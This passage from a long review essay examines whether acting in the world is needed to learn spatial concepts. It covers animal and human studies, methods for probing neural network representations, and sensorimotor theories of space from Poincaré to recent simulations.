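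The other half of the study showed an actor's movements only as 12 points of light on the joints. Three of the five participants had particular trouble recognizing arm actions this way, and two did not. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) added three more people and revised the earlier conclusion. On the ordinary clips, the group of eight still needed no more information than people with arms. On the light displays, the seven who had legs typically recognized 10 of the 20 arm actions and 18 of the 20 leg actions, compared with 14 and 17 for people with arms. The eighth, who had neither arms nor legs, did worse on both kinds of action.

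Participants made almost no errors when an actor mimed the same arm actions in full view, so the problem was the sparse display. Vannuscorps and Caramazza suggest that people with arms can silently rehearse a movement they don't immediately recognize, which gives them more time to identify it. They cite evidence that people born without upper limbs are worse at remembering hand postures, even for a few seconds. Some of the participants had partial hands or fingers, and one had working hands attached close to the shoulders, so the group had some experience of grasping.

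Similarly, *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* (2020) reports that some people born with facial paralysis recognize expressions efficiently. The paper calls this an "existence proof" that vision can support efficient recognition without help from the motor system. It also acknowledges that these people may have developed unusually efficient vision to compensate, in which case most people might still use imitation.

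Judging the position of a hand seems to depend more on having had two. In a common test, people decide whether a picture of a rotated hand shows a left or a right hand. As *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* explains, they are slower when their own hand would be hard to put in that position, which suggests that they imagine moving it. Maimon-Mor, Schone and colleagues (2020), in *Motor control drives visual bodily judgements*, found that people born with one hand made more errors on this test than people with two hands or people who had lost a hand later. But people born with one hand have also never seen a second hand of their own, so the study doesn't show whether the errors come from a lack of practice at moving it or at seeing it.

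All these people had moved in other ways throughout their lives and had lived among others who used their hands. Their results show that a person can understand an action without having the limb that performs it, but not what someone who had never moved at all would understand.

### People born without sight

Researchers can study blind people to learn what movement teaches without vision. In 1981 Barbara Landau, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Spelke studied Kelli, a two-year-old who had been blind from birth. They walked her from her mother's chair to three other places in a room, returning to the chair each time, then asked her to go directly from one of the three to another. She usually set off in about the right direction, though she had never taken these routes. To do this she had to combine the distances and angles of the routes she knew. Movement, together with touch and hearing, had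 given her a usable representation of the room, so a person can learn distances without seeing them.

Blind people also learn a lot about how things look. In 2019 Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny asked blind and sighted adults to order animals by size and height and to sort them by shape, skin texture and color. The two groups largely agreed on everything except color. Sighted people found color the easiest feature to put into words, so blind people weren't simply remembering descriptions. They seemed to infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

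Brain scans also show both similarities and differences between blind and sighted people. *Brain Signatures of Embodied Semantics and Language*, a consensus paper, reports that action verbs activate the same region of the left temporal lobe in both groups. Color words activate visual areas in sighted people, but people born blind rely more on regions associated with word meaning to process them. People born blind may therefore represent color in a different format, even when they would give the same answers about it as sighted people.

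Knowing a shape by touch does not automatically let a person recognize it by sight. In 2011 Held and his colleagues tested five young people in India who had just gained sight through surgery. They could match two shapes by touch or two shapes by sight almost perfectly, but when they had to pick out by sight a shape they had felt, they were right only 58% of the time, close to chance. Some did much better when tested again within days or weeks. Years of handling objects had given them a sense of shape, but they still had to connect it to what they saw.

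### Guided movement and the concept of distance

These findings support claims of different strength, and about different abilities:

| Finding | Strength of claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Kitten carousel and one-eye experiment | Enabling, for visually guided stepping in dark-raised kittens, unless attention explains the difference |
| Walk and colleagues' kittens | Contextual for walking; head and eye movements may still be necessary |
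| Prism adaptation | Contextual, since some people adapted without moving |
| Crawling and the joystick cart | Contextual at least, and possibly enabling, for wariness of heights; neither for seeing depth |
| People born without arms | Contextual, for recognizing arm actions when the view is poor |
| People born blind | None about action, but evidence that distance can be learned without sight |

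None of these studies establishes that movement is part of knowledge itself. An experiment that removes movement can show that learning fails without it, but something can be necessary for learning without being part of what is learned, as air is for a kitten.

The best evidence for an enabling claim comes from the kitten carousel, where researchers measured stepping and paw placement. A kitten could stretch out its paws at the right moment if its brain linked the rapid growth of an image to a command to the legs. That link wouldn't need to encode the distance to the table, and it wouldn't help the kitten compare the distances of two objects it wasn't approaching. Kittens recovering from early visual deprivation also regain visually guided skills and spatial vision on very different schedules, which suggests that different groups of neurons support them.

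In people, guiding movement and knowing about space are different abilities, because brain damage can remove one and leave the other largely intact. Melvyn Goodale and David Milner described a woman, known as D.F., who couldn't report the angle of a slot but could turn a card correctly to post it through. Patients with optic ataxia have roughly the opposite problem. They can often say where an object is but miss it when they reach.

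A concept of distance has to apply to more than one movement. Someone who has it can judge which of two trees is farther from a house, work out a shortcut, or know without setting out that a friend's home is far away. Kelli's new routes are better evidence of such a concept than a kitten's paw placement, because she used distances learned on some walks to plan a different one. She learned those distances by walking, but her success doesn't show that walking was the only way to learn them.

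## How to tell whether one representation is better than another

Researchers could judge Kelli's knowledge of the room only by where she walked. With an artificial network, they can also record every internal value, change some, and run the network again. They mainly use four tests: reading a property such as position out of the network's activity, comparing distances inside the network with distances in the world, changing the activity to see if behavior changes as predicted, and measuring how fast the network learns a new task. A representation can pass one test and fail another.

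### A code with the information but not the structure

Suppose a robot can stand at four positions on a line, and one internal value depends on where it is:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal value | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

A lookup probe, which stores the position that goes with each value, recovers the position perfectly. A linear probe, which can only multiply the value by one constant and add another, does no better here than guessing the middle of the line every time. Positions and values both average 2.5, and multiplying each position's deviation from that average by its value's deviation gives 0.75, −0.75, −0.75 and 0.75. These add up to zero, so the correlation is zero and the linear probe explains none of the variance.

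The distances in the code are misleading, because places that are farther apart on the line tend to have more similar values. The ends of the line are three steps apart, but their values (2 and 3) differ by only 1, while the values of neighboring positions differ by 2 or 3. Across all six pairs of positions, distance on the line and distance in the code have a correlation of −0.8.

This code identifies each position, but its values don't reflect the distances between positions. That is enough for a robot that only has to recognize position 3, but one that has to pick the nearer of two chargers can't simply compare values and would have to learn the distance for each pair of positions separately.

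### Reading a property out with a probe

To probe for position, researchers record a network's activity at many known positions, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. The line has only four positions and the lookup probe is trained on all of them, so its perfect score shows only that the four values differ.

A powerful probe can also succeed by learning the task itself instead of relying on what the representation encodes. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed how to detect this with probes that read parts of speech from a language network called ELMo. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "dog" might always count as a verb, and trained the probes again. A probe could learn these labels only by memorizing them word by word. A small neural network probe got 97.3% of the true labels right but also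 92.8% of the random ones, while a linear probe got 97.2% and 71.2%. The linear probe's success on the true labels is better evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech, because that probe was much worse at memorizing random labels.

For a continuous quantity such as position, researchers can shuffle the true values among the frames and compare errors. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses this score:

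1 − (error with true labels) / (error with shuffled labels)

If a probe is off by 2 meters on average with true labels and by 8 meters with shuffled ones, it scores 0.75. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) applies the same control to probes of increasing size, on networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. If a larger probe improves significantly more with true labels than with shuffled ones, the network probably holds information that the smaller probe couldn't extract.

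This control can also mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.5% on random labels. That score would make it the least selective probe in the paper, although a different test had found the opposite. The control assumes that the network doesn't help a probe learn random labels, but a network that keeps every word distinct makes the words easier to memorize.

A shuffled-label test also doesn't show how much of the result comes from training the network. Two cameras a step apart capture nearly the same picture, and even a network with random connections tends to respond similarly to similar pictures. Luo, Mok and Love (2024), in *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, trained linear probes on object-recognition networks' responses to views from 289 locations in a virtual room. At locations not used to train the probes, they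 recovered the viewer's position, heading and distance to the nearest wall much better than chance, even when the network was untrained. Researchers therefore have to show that a probe does better on the trained network than on an untrained copy before they credit training with a representation of space.

A probe's failure is weaker evidence than its success, because the network may encode the information in a form the probe can't read. For example, a network might encode heading as a point on a circle, which makes sense because 359° and 1° are nearly the same direction. A linear probe for degrees would make large errors near the jump from 359 to 0. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a similar result for language, where a non-linear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than linear ones.

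### Comparing distances

The geometry of a representation is the pattern of distances between its internal states. Gornet and Thomson (2023), in *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, measured it in a network trained to predict the next image along an agent's paths through a Minecraft landscape of 40 by 65 blocks. The network was a passive learner, since a separate program planned the paths and the network received no action labels. Distances between its internal states grew roughly with the logarithm of physical distance, so going from 10 to 20 blocks apart added about as much internal distance as going from 1 to 2. The internal distances therefore preserved the order of physical distances but not their ratios. The study compared only frames within 100 time steps of each other, so the result is weak evidence about places on opposite sides of the map.

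Distance comparisons depend most on the features that make activity vary most, which may not be the features that matter for the task. *Representation biases* (2025) describes a network that learned to classify inputs by an easy feature and by a hard one. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last internal layer and the hard one for about 5%, although the network had to report both. A video network might similarly encode position precisely but devote most of its variance to lighting. Its overall distances would then understate how well it encodes position. If rooms near the windows were brighter, however, the distances could overstate it. Comparisons between networks have the same weakness. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that two networks that both compute a hard feature can look less similar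 to each other than each does to a network that computes only simple features.

One remedy is to first find the part of the activity that varies with position, and then measure distances. *Unsupervised Emergence of Egocentric Spatial Structure from Sensorimotor Prediction* (Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz, 2019) does this with a linear fit. That fit is a probe, so it needs the same controls as any other probe.

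### Changing the activity

A probe shows what information a researcher can read from a network's activity, which may not be information the network uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, note that activity can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later step uses. Researchers can test whether a robot's network uses its code for distance with a method called activation patching. They record the activity with a wall one meter away, run the network again with the wall three meters away, and replace the distance code with the one from the first run. If the network relies on that code, the robot should brake as though the wall were one meter away.

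The scrambled four-position code could pass such a test. If the robot has learned to decode it in later computation, changing the value from 2 to 3 makes the robot act as though it had jumped from one end of the line to the other. In an orderly code, the same change would make the robot act as though it had moved one step, so the size of the effect would still reveal the disorder.

Another method is to delete a piece of information from the network's activity and see whether performance suffers. The usual version removes the single direction in the activity that a probe has found, but *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this doesn't delete the information. Suppose a network stores the same value twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy disables the probe, but a new probe can read the second. Performance collapses if the network used the first copy and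 doesn't change if it used the second, so neither result shows whether the network needs the information.

Jiang instead removed one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance, then compared the damage with that caused by removing the same number of random directions. One network that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones lost only 0.02% of its accuracy when Jiang removed a single direction, but nearly all of it after the full deletion. This method can still leave behind information that linear probes can't detect.

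To patch a variable, researchers first need a mapping that specifies which activity represents it. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that under fairly weak assumptions, a sufficiently complex mapping can match any network to any algorithm. They obtained perfect patching scores on a grammatical task using language networks with random connections, even though those networks can't do the task. As with probes, researchers should keep the mapping simple and run the same test on an untrained network.

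### Learning something new

An orderly code should also help with tasks nobody planned for during training. Suppose the robot has to learn how much energy it needs to return to position 1. The correct answers for the four positions are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the robot has seen only the first three. If its internal values are in the same order as the positions, a straight line through these examples correctly predicts 3 for the last position. With the scrambled code, the best-fitting straight line predicts about 0.9.

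The number of examples a learner needs can show differences between representations that final accuracy does not. Hewitt and Liang describe a 2018 study in which Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman probed networks for parts of speech. With a full training set, the probes did almost as well on an untrained network as on trained ones, but with fewer examples they did clearly better on the trained networks. Barez and colleagues describe a related measure, minimum description length, which accounts for both a probe's accuracy and its complexity. For example, a straight line can be described with two numbers regardless of how many positions it covers, while a lookup table needs an entry for each position.

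Learning speed depends on the task, however. A representation that encodes distance clearly may be a poor basis for learning about color. If researchers retrain the whole network rather than a small readout on top of it, they also measure how easily its connections change, which is a different property.

### A fair comparison of four learners

The same tests can compare passive and interactive learners, provided the learners differ in only one respect at a time. Suppose a robot explores a building under its own control and collects a million frames. Researchers then train three more networks on its recordings, so that all four receive the same images:

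| Learner | What it receives | Ingredient added |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled stills | The frames in random order | None |
| Ordered video | The frames in their original order | Order in time |
| Video with recorded actions (the yoked control) | The ordered frames and the robot's action labels | Knowledge of the actions |
| Self-controlled experience | Frames and actions that result from its own choices | Choice of data |

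The robot's body and interventions are the same throughout, so this design can't show whether they matter. To test the body, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with a different robot. To test interventions, they could compare recordings of random actions with recordings of actions chosen to suit each situation.

Gornet and Thomson compared a network trained to predict the next image with one trained to reproduce single images, which is close to comparing video with stills. The second network was trained on the same number of samples but had no information about their order. When they probed both networks for position, 80% of the errors were below 7.3 blocks for the predictor and below 13.1 blocks for the other network. But the two networks also had different training tasks, and only the predictor received past frames during the test.

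Past frames matter most where places look alike. In another experiment, a circular corridor contained two identical red rooms, and only the predictor could tell them apart. No network could distinguish the rooms from a single frame, however it was trained, because the frames are the same. A fairer test would give both networks the same training task and the same frames at test time. Action labels raise a similar problem because a network that receives them during the test can compute its position by adding up its movements.

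The last step, from recorded actions to self-control, works differently in machines than in animals. Held and Hein could give two kittens nearly the same view but couldn't make them equally attentive. Two copies of a program that start with the same connections and train on the same data in the same way end up identical, even if one of them chose the data. Choosing can therefore affect what a program learns only through the data it produces. Researchers still need to test whether data suited to one learner's current gaps are equally useful to a learner that started with different connections and has other gaps. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a pair a tandem. The experiment needs many pairs with different starting connections, since a single pair might differ by luck.

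Many published comparisons don't use shared recordings, so equal numbers of frames don't guarantee equal coverage. A robot that spends an hour turning in one corner collects as many frames as one that tours the building. Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues trained their model on the recorded paths of real mice, which it could not control, in a maze with 127 places, using roughly as much experience as their artificial agents had. The model's internal geometry resembled that of the exploratory agents when the mice had explored widely, and was closer to that of mildly reward-driven agents when the mice had explored less. Depending on whose paths it learned from, a passive learner could thus appear better than an interactive learner that kept returning to the same reward, or worse than one that explored. Researchers can check for this by measuring how evenly each learner's frames are spread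 over the possible places and movements.

Model size can also produce a false difference. A network that takes in actions needs extra connections, which might improve its predictions even if the actions were useless. Giving the video-only network random action labels would keep the two networks the same size. The layers that researchers probe should also have the same number of units, because a linear probe with more inputs can fit more patterns, including accidental ones.

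## How an agent can learn the structure of space from its own movements

Comparing learners can show that action labels help, but not why they should help with space in particular. Henri Poincaré gave a reason in 1895. He imagined a brain that knows nothing about the outside world and has access only to the signals it receives from its senses and sends to its muscles. These signals look nothing like space. The receptors in a human retina are dense in the middle and sparse toward the edge, while the space people perceive has three dimensions and is the same everywhere. Poincaré thought the brain could still get the idea of space by learning which changes in its sensations it can undo.

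### Changes that movement can cancel

Terekhov and O'Regan (2016), in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents*, explain the idea with a red ball. The ball moves one meter away from a viewer, and its image on the viewer's retina shrinks. If the viewer then walks one meter in the same direction, the original image returns. The ball's movement is a compensable change, because the environment causes it and the viewer can cancel it by moving. If someone paints the ball blue or dims the lights, the viewer cannot restore the original image by moving.

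Before it has any concept of space, a brain can therefore sort sensory changes into those it can cancel by moving and those it can't. To an outside observer, the changes it can cancel are displacements. The size of the canceling movement gives the distance. If an object moves one meter away, walking one meter toward it cancels the change, whether the object is a ball, a chair or a cat, even though the three produce different images. So the brain can describe a displacement by the movement that cancels it, without including what it saw.

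*A Non-linear Approach to Space Dimension Perception by a Naive Agent* (2018) adds that for Poincaré these displacements form a mathematical group. Two displacements in a row amount to another displacement, and every displacement can be reversed. The number of independent displacements in the group is directly related to the number of dimensions the agent perceives.

### Counting the dimensions of space

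Philipona, O'Regan and Nadal (2003), in *Is there something out there?*, turned this idea into a procedure that a simulated organism can use to work out the dimension of its space, whatever its senses and muscles are like. The organism first sets aside the signals that never change while it keeps still, since these tell it only about its own body. It then counts the independent ways in which its remaining sensations can vary. The Neurorobotics Project's *Inferring Space from Sensorimotor Dependencies*, which documents a later version of the program, gives the formula:

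d = p + e − b

Here p is the number of independent changes when only the body moves, e is the number when only the environment changes, and b is the number when both change. A change that either can produce is counted in both p and e but only once in b. So d = p + e − b is the number of independent changes that the body and the environment share, which are the compensable ones.

Suppose an eye can slide along a rail and adjust its pupil while it watches a lamp on a parallel rail. The body can vary the image in two ways (p = 2) and the lamp in one (e = 1). Moving the lamp left has the same effect as sliding the eye right, so the body and lamp together produce only two kinds of change (b = 2). The formula gives d = 2 + 1 − 2 = 1, and the agent correctly concludes that space has one dimension. If someone can also dim the lamp, e rises to 2 but b stays at 2, because opening the pupil cancels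 the dimming. The agent now gets d = 2 and treats brightness as a second dimension of space.

In *Discovering space*, Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues (2018) accept this consequence, since on their account what an agent regards as space depends on what its body can do. An extra "spatial" dimension of this kind would look like a mistake to an outside observer, but it would be useful to an agent that can compensate for changes along it. Conversely, an agent that can't move in some direction will treat displacements in that direction as changes in the object itself, much as people see a rotating four-dimensional cube as a solid that keeps changing shape.

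In *Perception of the structure of the physical world using unknown multimodal sensors*, Philipona, O'Regan and colleagues tested a more robust version of the procedure on a simulated rat's head. The head had two eyes with 80 light-sensitive cells in total, two ears and eight whiskers. The simulation randomly mixed these 90 signals into 300 sensory values and used another random mixture to link 300 motor values to the head's 16 controls, so it was impossible to tell from any single value what it measured or moved.

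The program found 14 independent ways the body could vary the sensory input. Six were movements of the whole head. Each eye added three rotations and one control over how much light came in, since the pupil and the eyelids had the same effect. The environment had 27 ways, because each of its nine lights could move in three dimensions. The body and the environment together had only 35, so 14 + 27 − 35 = 6 were common to both. Six is also the number of independent ways a solid object can move in three-dimensional space (three translations and three rotations). The pupils didn't add a seventh shared way because the lights never changed in brightness.

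The program also worked out motor commands for the six movements. These commands moved the head as a rigid whole, whereas random commands had also changed where the eyes pointed and how far the pupils and eyelids opened. The program couldn't yet tell translations from rotations, and an agent can't work out how far apart two places are just from knowing that space has three dimensions.

### Distance on a line

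A small example shows how an agent can get distances. Suppose an agent has one color sensor, which a muscle moves along a painted strip. The sensor can stop at five evenly spaced positions, 0 to 4, but the agent knows only a muscle reading, which happens to be the square of the position. The strip then slides one place to the right:

| Muscle reading | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
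| Color before the strip slides | red | green | blue | yellow | white |
| Color afterwards | black | red | green | blue | yellow |

As long as the strip stays still, the agent can predict perfectly by memorizing the color at each reading, without any notion of distance. After the strip slides, the agent has to change its reading from 0 to 1 to see red again, from 1 to 4 to see green, from 4 to 9 to see blue, and from 9 to 16 to see yellow. These four pairs form a matching rule. A strip with five other colors would give the same rule, because the rule depends only on how far the strip moved.

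All four changes of reading cancel the same displacement, so they must be equally long, even though the readings differ by 1, 3, 5 and 7. The agent can therefore relabel its readings as 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are the true positions. Applying the rule twice takes 0 to 4 and 1 to 9. The agent would find the same rule if the strip slid two places, so it can infer that this displacement is twice as long as the first. It can't learn whether one place is a centimeter or a meter, but it doesn't need to. If someone repaints the strip in new colors, the agent finds no matches and gets no rule.

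*Learning abstract perceptual notions* (Terekhov and O'Regan, 2019) describes a simulation of this kind that Terekhov and O'Regan first presented in 2014. Their agent had two light sensors a fixed distance apart, because a single sensor often receives the same amount of light in two different places. The muscle reading gave a heavily distorted measure of the sensors' positions. The agent collected matching rules from 191 displacements in front of five randomly placed lights and used them to correct the distances between its readings. The corrected scale closely matched the sensors' true positions. But Terekhov and O'Regan wrote the search for matches by hand, so the simulation shows that the information is available to such an agent, but not that an ordinary learning method would find it.

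### Spatial notions without a concept of space

The agent in *Space as an Invention of Active Agents* had a small retina that it could slide in two dimensions within its body. It learned 8,281 matching rules and used them for three tasks that seem to require spatial notions. After seeing a circle of lights move, it recognized the same displacement when a square, a triangle or a star made it. It could tell whether the circle had changed shape while the agent was jumping to a new place. It recognized that a path of two, three or four legs led to the same place as a direct move.

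Learning space this way depends on objects that mostly keep their shape. Poincaré thought that people would never have developed spatial perception in a world without rigid objects. When Terekhov and O'Regan let the lights shift and stretch at once, the rules for these changes contained less than 3% as many pairs as the rule for a rigid displacement, and they varied with the arrangement of the lights. An agent could therefore ignore such changes by discarding rules with few pairs.

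Without assuming that space exists, Terekhov and O'Regan then identify two conditions that the procedure requires. The agent must be able to change something that affects its sensations, and the environment must often undergo changes that the agent can cancel in the same way whatever the environment contains. These changes must also combine as displacements do.

They describe an agent that meets both conditions without moving through space. It hears only continuous notes, through a single hair cell that it can stiffen to respond to higher notes. When a chord shifts up by some interval, the agent can retune the cell and get its earlier sensation back. The same rule works for every chord that shifts by that interval. Such an agent would treat pitch as a line along which chords move, so it would perceive a piece of music somewhat as we perceive movement in a silent film.

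The example shows that an agent can build spatial notions without starting from a concept of space, as long as its world contains changes it can compensate for by moving. The paper suggests that physical space, too, may be only a construct of the perceiver. The example doesn't establish that, because an agent in a world with real space would learn the same kind of rules.

### From a map of neighbors to a map of distances

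A subway map usually shows correctly which stations are neighbors, but not how far apart they are. Mathematicians call the first kind of structure topology and the second a metric. Laflaquière, O'Regan and colleagues separated the two using a simulated arm with four joints and an eye at its tip. The eye had six light receptors and faced an object made of ten lights. Each time the object moved, the program searched for a posture that restored the receptors' earlier readings.

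The resulting map placed the right points next to each other, but the flat area that the eye had covered appeared as a tube because the map's distances came from the joint angles. The researchers flattened the map by canceling each displacement from many starting postures and making all the canceling movements equally long, as in the example of the strip. When the program planned a shortest route on the tube-shaped map, the eye followed a curve, but with the flat map it moved in a nearly straight line.

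The simulation computed the canceling postures from the arm's true geometry and the object's true displacement, neither of which a naive agent would know. In 2019, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz avoided these shortcuts by training a neural network only on prediction.

### Learning space by predicting sensations

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz write the agent's situation as a mapping:

s = φ_ε(m)

Here m is the motor state, meaning the posture of the body, s is the sensation, and ε stands for the state of the environment. The mapping has two stages. The posture determines the sensor's position x relative to the agent's base, and the position and the environment together determine the sensation, s = g(x, ε). Moving the whole environment by some displacement δ has the same effect on the sensation as moving the sensor by the opposite amount:

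g(x, ε + δ) = g(x − δ, ε)

Suppose the sensor gets one sensation at x₁ and another at x₂. The environment then moves by δ, and the sensor finds the same two sensations at x₁′ and x₂′. If no two places look alike, x₁ = x₁′ − δ and x₂ = x₂′ − δ. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

x₂ − x₁ = x₂′ − x₁′

so the two movements of the sensor are equal in length and direction. Since δ has dropped out, the agent doesn't need to know how far the environment moved.

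The network had two parts. An encoder turned each posture into a code r of three numbers. A predictor took the code of the current posture, the code of the next posture and the current sensation, and produced a prediction ŝ of the next sensation. Training minimized the average squared error over K transitions, each of which was a step from one posture and sensation to the next:

Loss = (1/K) · Σ |ŝ − s|²

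No term in the loss depends on the sensor's position or on how the codes are arranged. Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz expected spatial structure to emerge because it helps with prediction. For example, if two postures have always produced the same sensation, giving them the same code lets the network apply what it learns about one to the other.

They tested this in two simulated worlds. The first was a 10 by 10 grid of squares whose edges joined up, so a sensor that left on one side came back on the other. Each square gave four sensory values, which changed smoothly from square to square. The agent's sensor could reach an area of 5 by 5 squares around its base. The agent had three motors. One moved the sensor sideways and another moved it up and down, both in a distorted way, and the third did nothing.

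In the second world, a three-segment arm moved a small color camera at a fixed height in a room with 16 objects. The network received the camera's 16 by 16 pixels as a list of 768 numbers, with no information about which pixels were next to each other.

In each world the agent explored in three ways, named after the order in which the motor state (M) and the environment (E) changed:

| Exploration | When the environment moved | Structure that the researchers expected |
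|---|---|---|
| MEM | Between the two sensations of each transition | None |
| MM | Never | Topology |
| MME | After each transition | Topology and metric |

To compare the codes with the sensor's true positions, Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz used two measures of dissimilarity. For any two of N sampled postures i and j, let Rᵢⱼ be the distance between their codes and Xᵢⱼ the distance between the sensor positions, each divided by the largest such distance. The first measure is

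D_topo = (1/N²) · Σ Rᵢⱼ · e^(−50·Xᵢⱼ)

The exponential is 1 when two postures put the sensor in the same place and shrinks quickly as the positions move apart, so D_topo is large when nearby positions have distant codes. In the grid world, even neighboring squares get a weight below 0.0002, so D_topo measures almost only whether postures that put the sensor on the same square have the same code.

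The second measure starts with a linear fit of the positions to the codes. Let Fᵢⱼ be the distance between two fitted positions, divided by the largest true distance:

D_metric = (1/N²) · Σ |Fᵢⱼ − Xᵢⱼ|

For the painted strip, the raw muscle readings would score about 0.11 and the corrected ones 0.

### What the network learned

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz ran each combination of world and exploration 50 times. In the grid world under MEM, the network couldn't predict the next sensation because the environment had moved in the meantime, so it learned to output the average sensation, and its codes had no consistent arrangement. Under MM, it predicted well and gave the same code to all postures that put the sensor on the same square. In a plot of one randomly chosen run, neighboring squares had neighboring codes, but the distances between codes didn't match the distances between squares. D_metric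 was between its values for the other two conditions.

Under MME, D_metric was very low and varied little between runs. After the linear fit, the codes in the plotted run lined up with the true grid. The network predicted about as well under MM, so accurate prediction alone doesn't guarantee that a network has learned distances. The network learned distances only from data in which the same pair of sensations occurred at different postures.

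The arm gave similar results, except that under MM the network sometimes gave similar codes to postures that were far apart, because parts of a room can look alike and so produce similar pictures. Under MME, the room's movements removed this ambiguity, because two places that look alike when the room is in one position usually don't when it is in another.

The other difference was that the codes under MEM partly reflected the layout of space, which they should not have done. This happened because the room had walls. When the arm reaches to the right, the far left of the room is never in view, however the room shifts, so each posture has its own range of typical views, and nearby postures have similar ranges. The network could use these typical views to reduce its error slightly. The grid world had no edges and showed no such effect. Since real rooms have walls, data that seem to lack any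 consistent link between movement and sensation may still contain some information about which positions are close together.

The results hardly depended on the details of the network or the body. They were similar when the codes had 25 numbers instead of three, and when the bodies had six motors. The researchers used a larger encoder for the six-motor bodies and twice as many transitions for the six-motor arm. With the camera, the network learned the layout even though it was too small to predict the pictures accurately. Most of the variation between runs came from the randomness of training, since 50 networks trained on the same data varied about as much.

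### Action labels without choice

Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz liken MEM to the data that a passive agent receives in ordinary machine learning. The comparison suits a collection of unrelated photographs better than video, where most of the scene usually stays in place from one frame to the next. MEM also includes the motor state at every step, as the other two conditions do. The experiment therefore shows what a network can learn when it is given motor states, but not what it would fail to learn without them. A direct test would have to hide the motor states. Since the codes in this experiment represent motor states, the test would also have to look for spatial structure in another part of the network.

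The results do not support the idea that the learner must choose its own movements. The program picked every posture at random and collected all 150,000 transitions before training began. The network therefore learned passively, and a yoked control with the same records would have learned exactly as much.

Terekhov and O'Regan call an agent's own actions "crucial for the acquisition of the notion of space" and cite Held and Hein's kitten experiment in support. But their procedure uses only pairs of muscle readings and sensations. Although acting is an obvious way to get these pairs, a second agent without muscles could compute the same rules from the same records. They also grant that an agent may be able to reconstruct space without acting if it knows in advance that space exists.

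Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz note that a reading of the body's posture can replace the motor state, so commands to the muscles aren't essential either. This fits the finding that 16-week-old babies could tell their own motion from an object's while someone else was moving them.

On this account, being carried can even be useful. An agent senses the same thing whether the environment moves or its own base moves the opposite way, so MME is equivalent to carrying the agent to a new spot without telling it how far, and letting it look around before carrying it on. A kitten in Held and Hein's gondola could turn its head as it traveled, so it may have learned the layout of the space around its head even though it couldn't use it to guide its legs.

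The way the program moved the arm probably mattered. It chose postures at random, so they didn't depend on what was in front of the camera. If a human demonstrator had always pointed the camera at the nearest lamp, the picture would have been much the same in every posture, and training would have done little to make the network give different postures different codes.

### How much of "far" and "up" this explains

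The metric the network learned is not yet ordinary distance. Because D_metric begins with a linear fit, a code that stretched the square grid into rectangles would score as well as a perfect copy. An agent using such a code could tell that two steps forward are twice as long as one, but not whether a step forward is as long as a step sideways. Rotation could supply that comparison, since a stick keeps its length when it turns. Neither simulation included rotation, and Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz list three-dimensional movement with rotations as the next step.

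The codes also describe only where the agent's own sensor is, whereas "far" usually describes an object. Poincaré proposed that an agent could represent the distance to an object by the movement needed to reach it. Laflaquière and colleagues consider this the right way to extend the theory, but they point out that if one chair moves in a furnished room, no movement of the agent restores the whole view, because following the chair shifts everything else. The agent would have to match only the part of its view that contains the chair, which requires some ability to pick out objects. It also has to be able to move more often than its surroundings change, or it can't tell the effects of its movements from other changes.

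An agent can cancel a vertical displacement in the same way as a horizontal one, so it can't learn which direction is "up" from compensable changes alone. It would need something else, such as gravity, to identify the vertical.

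## What images, video and recorded actions can each determine in principle

Video shows dropped objects falling, so a passive learner could in principle discover which way is vertical without moving. But some kinds of data contain no information about certain facts about space, and no amount of training on such data will supply them. A structure is called identifiable from a given kind of data if that data is enough, in principle, to single out the true structure. If a network misses a structure that is identifiable from video, it needs more footage or a better method. Otherwise, it needs another kind of data or an assumption that happens to be right.

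### Disentangling space

*Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) describes the structure of a world by the changes that can happen in it. In its example, an object on a grid can step left, right, up or down, and can change color in steps around a circle of hues. The grid wraps around at its edges, like the one in Laflaquière and Garcia Ortiz's simulation. These changes are symmetries because the object remains the same object. A sideways step changes its horizontal position but not its vertical position or color.

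On their definition, a representation is disentangled if it consists of separate parts, each of which responds to one kind of change and ignores the others. Write w for a state of the world, f(w) for its code and g for a change. The representation has to satisfy

f(g · w) = g · f(w)

so encoding the world after a change must give the same result as encoding it before and then applying a matching change to the code. A learner therefore needs a code for each state and also a rule for what each change does to the code.

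Some changes can't be separated in this way. Giving a book a quarter turn about one axis and then another leaves it facing differently than making the same turns in the reverse order, so all rotations have to share one part of the code. The definition also doesn't determine how to divide the changes. Horizontal and vertical position could form one part or two, and an unnatural division might mix position with color. Higgins and colleagues suggest that agents could find the natural division by acting, and that gravity could help them separate vertical from horizontal movement, but they leave the method to future work.

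### Why still images don't fix an order

Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019), in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, proved that unordered still images can't determine a representation of this kind. Suppose an object's color cycles from red to green to blue in one world, and from red to blue to green in another. Both worlds contain the same three colors, so they can produce the same set of photographs. But no single rule can give the right color after red in both worlds. The proof generalizes this example by shuffling the order of the states along any dimension.

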